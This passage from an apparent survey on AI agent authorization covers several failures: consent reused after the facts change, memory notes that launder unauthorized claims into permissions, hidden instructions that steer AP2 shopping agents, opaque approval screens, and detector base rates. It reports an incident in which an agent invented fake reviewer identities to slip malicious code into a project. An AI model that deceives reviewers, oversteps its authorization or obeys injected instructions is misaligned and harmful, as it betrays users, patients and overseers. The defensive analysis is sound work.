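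*When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) deals with standing approvals that an agent uses again after circumstances have changed. For example, the hospital might let the laboratory's agent fetch a file at any time. The file contains only counts, but a month later somebody adds patients' names. The next request still matches the approval exactly, though the hospital would never have approved sharing the names. In the paper's tests, some attacks succeeded even when the system required an exact match. The paper recommends storing the facts that an approval depended on and asking again if they change. In this example, storing a hash of the file would reveal the change, but every harmless update would then need a new approval.

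### When a note in memory becomes a permission

Agents that work for weeks condense old conversations into short notes. Suppose the contractor's agent tells the data agent in October that it has clearance for patient rows, and the data agent notes "Contractor has clearance for patient rows." When the data agent reads the note in November, it can't tell that the claim came only from the contractor's agent.

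Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, tested this with 350 pairs of customer-service conversations. In one version of each pair, the user stated a fact or decision. In the other, the same statement came only from a source that couldn't authorize the later action, such as an outside report. Seven models each condensed the conversations with seven sets of instructions, most of them adapted from existing memory software. In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least one unauthorized claim ended up in the notes as if it had authority. These are the averages:

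| What happened to an unauthorized claim | Share |
|---|---|
| The note gave it more authority than its source had | 17.8% |
| The note kept the limits of its source | 8.2% |
| The model left it out | 74.0% |

Low error rates therefore often meant that the model had dropped the claim, and the 49th combination passed only because it recorded none of the claims. When the researchers required models to keep the claim, 55.8% of claims gained authority. Also telling them to keep the source reduced this to 9.9%.

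In another experiment, the models received a finished note and a task that depended on it:

| What the note contained | Unauthorized actions | Authorized tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The claim and its source, in words | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| The claim and a label stating its authority | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| All three | 2.7% | 53.9% |

The two figures in the first row are nearly equal because both versions of the conversation led to the same note, so no model could have told the versions apart. The second row is more worrying because the models acted on the claim 40.5% of the time even though those notes included its source.

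Zhan and colleagues then had a model work out the labels automatically. Unauthorized actions fell from 59 of 350 to none, and the number of completed tasks hardly changed. On the 70 pairs held out for the final test, unauthorized actions fell from 10 to none, which is still compatible with a true rate of about 4%. The labels depend on an accurate record of who said what, and the tests assume that an attacker can't alter that record.

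A false claim of consent can enter an agent's memory without anyone planting it. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) studies cases in which an agent's own updates to its notes gradually create a permission that contradicts the true record. *SAFE-Mem* (2026) proposes labelling each remembered claim with its kind, authority and scope, and linking it to the original sentence. For patient data, the hospital could use a stricter rule that lets the data agent use a note to find a signed grant, but never as a substitute for one. The server would decide from the ledger, as with the enforced gate that checked Qwen's proposals.

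### Misleading an agent before it signs

A signature is valid even if the signer relied on false information. Evidence that merchants can steer AP2 purchases this way before anyone signs comes from *Whispers of Wealth* (Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta, 2026). They built a shopping agent with Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked it for basketball shoes. The agent ranked one product first in all 10 trials when they hid instructions in its description, and in none of 10 without them. In a separate test, a dishonest user got the agent to reveal another customer's data in 2 of 10 trials. The study used one model and one request, and it measured the ranking, not completed purchases.

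Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, ran a much larger test on AP2's sample software. Hidden instructions changed the contents of the signed cart in 56% of trials with one small Gemini model. False statements about the products, without any instructions, led a newer small Gemini model to recommend the more expensive product in 73.3% of trials. This rate ranged from 23.3% to 73.3% across 17 Google models, and was 41.1% for GPT-5.5 and 1.2% for Claude Opus 5. Claude Opus 5 often responded by checking the claim with the merchant or suggesting another product.

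Louck and colleagues then added checks that compare the signed cart with the products the agent had seen. The checks caught every kind of altered cart tested, without false alarms. But they rejected none of 68 carts from agents misled by a false statement, because each cart contained a real product at its listed price.

Another rule requires the user's confirmation when the agent picks a product that costs more than the cheapest one that fits the request. It flagged all 68 carts. It also interrupted all 16 honest requests for a better product in which the user had named no budget, but none of the 8 with a budget. Louck and colleagues conclude that stating a budget removes the unnecessary questions without weakening the protection. That seems wrong, because by their own description the rule doesn't require confirmation for purchases within the budget. If the researcher at the laboratory allowed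 $3,000 for a trip, a false statement could still steer her agent from a $2,000 fare to the $2,900 one.

People can also be misled even when the screen is accurate. In a scenario from *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a user wants a camera for $50. One part of the shopping system is supposed to warn the user if a mandate goes beyond the request, but it accepts the merchant's explanation and gives no warning. The user approves the broader terms, and the merchant later charges $80.

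Some approval screens don't identify the action being approved. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) describes a system in which a payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced identical approval requests. In several agent frameworks, the approval step runs inside the agent's own program, so the agent could answer the request itself. The paper proposes a separate device that shows the exact action and signs it. This prevents the action from being swapped after approval, provided the device displays it accurately.

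The hospital also needs someone to ask the ethics committee whether it has extended the study. If the contractor sends a document stating that the committee has extended it to 2028, the official who signs the new grant may understand exactly what the grant permits and still be wrong about the extension.

### Invented approvals and fake reviewers

An agent can also claim approval from people it made up. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published an incident report about its own cybersecurity tests, which Alspach (2026) quotes in *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing*. According to The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests*, agents took 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 runs between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

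In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and created several online identities to win approval for it. One identity claimed to have reviewed the code and found no malware, and another thanked it for the independent review. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. A human maintainer spotted the malicious code and rejected it. Khaleej Times' *UK's AI safety test exposes how agents insert malicious codes* (2026) adds that AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the usual cybersecurity filters, and that AISI found no resulting harm.

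The fake reviewers could have satisfied a rule such as "two approvals from different accounts". If the hospital uses such a rule, it needs identity binding to confirm that the accounts belong to different people.

The 10 runs out of 122 include other kinds of unauthorized action, so they don't give a rate for invented approvals. No published study seems to measure how often agents invent approvals, or how often they accept another agent's false claim of approval.

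The nearest figures on false claims of consent come from *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), which tested false claims in general. In its deception tests, one agent tried to get another's approval. The second agent approved about 40% to 44% of requests when the conversation contained a false claim and 27% when it didn't. The difference was large in one test environment (48% with a false claim, 16% without) and small in another (48% with, 44% without). The comparison doesn't prove that the false claims caused the approvals, because the conversations may have differed in other ways.

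Repetition can make a false claim more convincing. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026), agents accepted a made-up claim 88.1% of the time when one of ten search results supported it, and at least 98% of the time when five or more did. The claims weren't about permissions, but a data agent that looks for confirmation of the contractor's story could end up reading several documents that the contractor wrote.

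### Why most alarms can be wrong

The hospital might use a detector, perhaps a language model, to look for stretched purposes and misleading requests. Even a good detector can be wrong most of the time when it raises an alarm, because most claims are honest. With invented numbers, suppose that 1% of 10,000 claims are false, and that the detector catches 95% of the false claims and wrongly flags 2% of the honest ones:

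| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Honest claims | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 293 | 9,707 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 293 flagged claims, or 32%, are false. A flag is still useful to the hospital because it raises the chance that a claim is false from 1% to 32%. Only 0.05% of unflagged claims are false.

Catching more of the false claims would hardly help. If the detector caught all 100, 34% of its flags would be right. If it caught no more false claims but wrongly flagged only 0.2% of honest ones, 83% of its flags would be right. Louck and colleagues measured a false-positive rate of 12% for their text scanner in a stress test, and at that rate only 7% of the flags would be right.

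It makes sense to run exact checks first, such as verifying a signature or counting earlier uses, because they rarely reject an honest claim and leave fewer false claims for the detector to find. The remaining claims are mostly honest, though, so a larger share of the detector's flags will be wrong.

At five minutes each, the 293 flags would take a person about 24 hours to review, with two-thirds of that time spent on honest claims. Reviewers may also become less careful. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that human reviewers' approval rate for code changes from AI agents rose from 30.7% in January 2025 to 41.7% in July, while their rate for changes from people fell from 37.8% to 29.1% by June. This is consistent with reviewers trusting the agents more, but the agents' code may also have improved.

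### Wrongful refusal and wrongful access

Whether the data agent should refuse a flagged claim depends on what each kind of mistake costs. If p is the chance that the claim is false, refusing is cheaper when

p × cost of wrongful access > (1 − p) × cost of wrongful refusal

Suppose that wrongly exporting patient rows costs 100 units and wrongly refusing an export costs 1, because the contractor loses an hour. For simple counts of patients, suppose that wrongful access costs 1 and wrongful refusal 5. The total costs for the 10,000 claims would be:

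| Request | Allow every claim | Refuse flagged claims |
|---|---|---|
| Export patient rows | 10,000 | 698 |
| Count patients | 100 | 995 |

The same detector greatly reduces the hospital's losses on exports, but when agents only want counts, it leads to losses about ten times as large as having no detector. These losses are hard to estimate in practice. Wrongful refusals mostly harm the contractor and leaks mostly harm the patients, so the hospital may underestimate both.

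Even for sensitive data, wrongly refusing a request can be worse than wrongly granting it. If an emergency doctor's agent asks for an unconscious patient's allergies, a delay could kill the patient. Many hospitals let staff override access controls in an emergency and review the access afterwards, and they could do the same for agents.

For less urgent requests, the data agent can grant partial access. It can give the contractor the counts immediately and hold the rows until someone at the hospital has called the laboratory on a number the hospital already had.

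Agents can also complete more tasks safely if a refusal comes with a reason. In Xu and colleagues' tests on 100 tasks under attack, agents completed 9 safely after a plain refusal, 37 after a structured one, and 55 when they used the reason to make a new plan. But reasons can help an attacker. ScopeGate's fixed lists held up against a model that read every reason. Louck and colleagues' text scanner was easier to evade, and attackers who could see its verdicts reworded most of their cart instructions until they passed. The data agent can therefore safely say "this recipient is not on the list", but it shouldn't explain which phrase triggered the detector.
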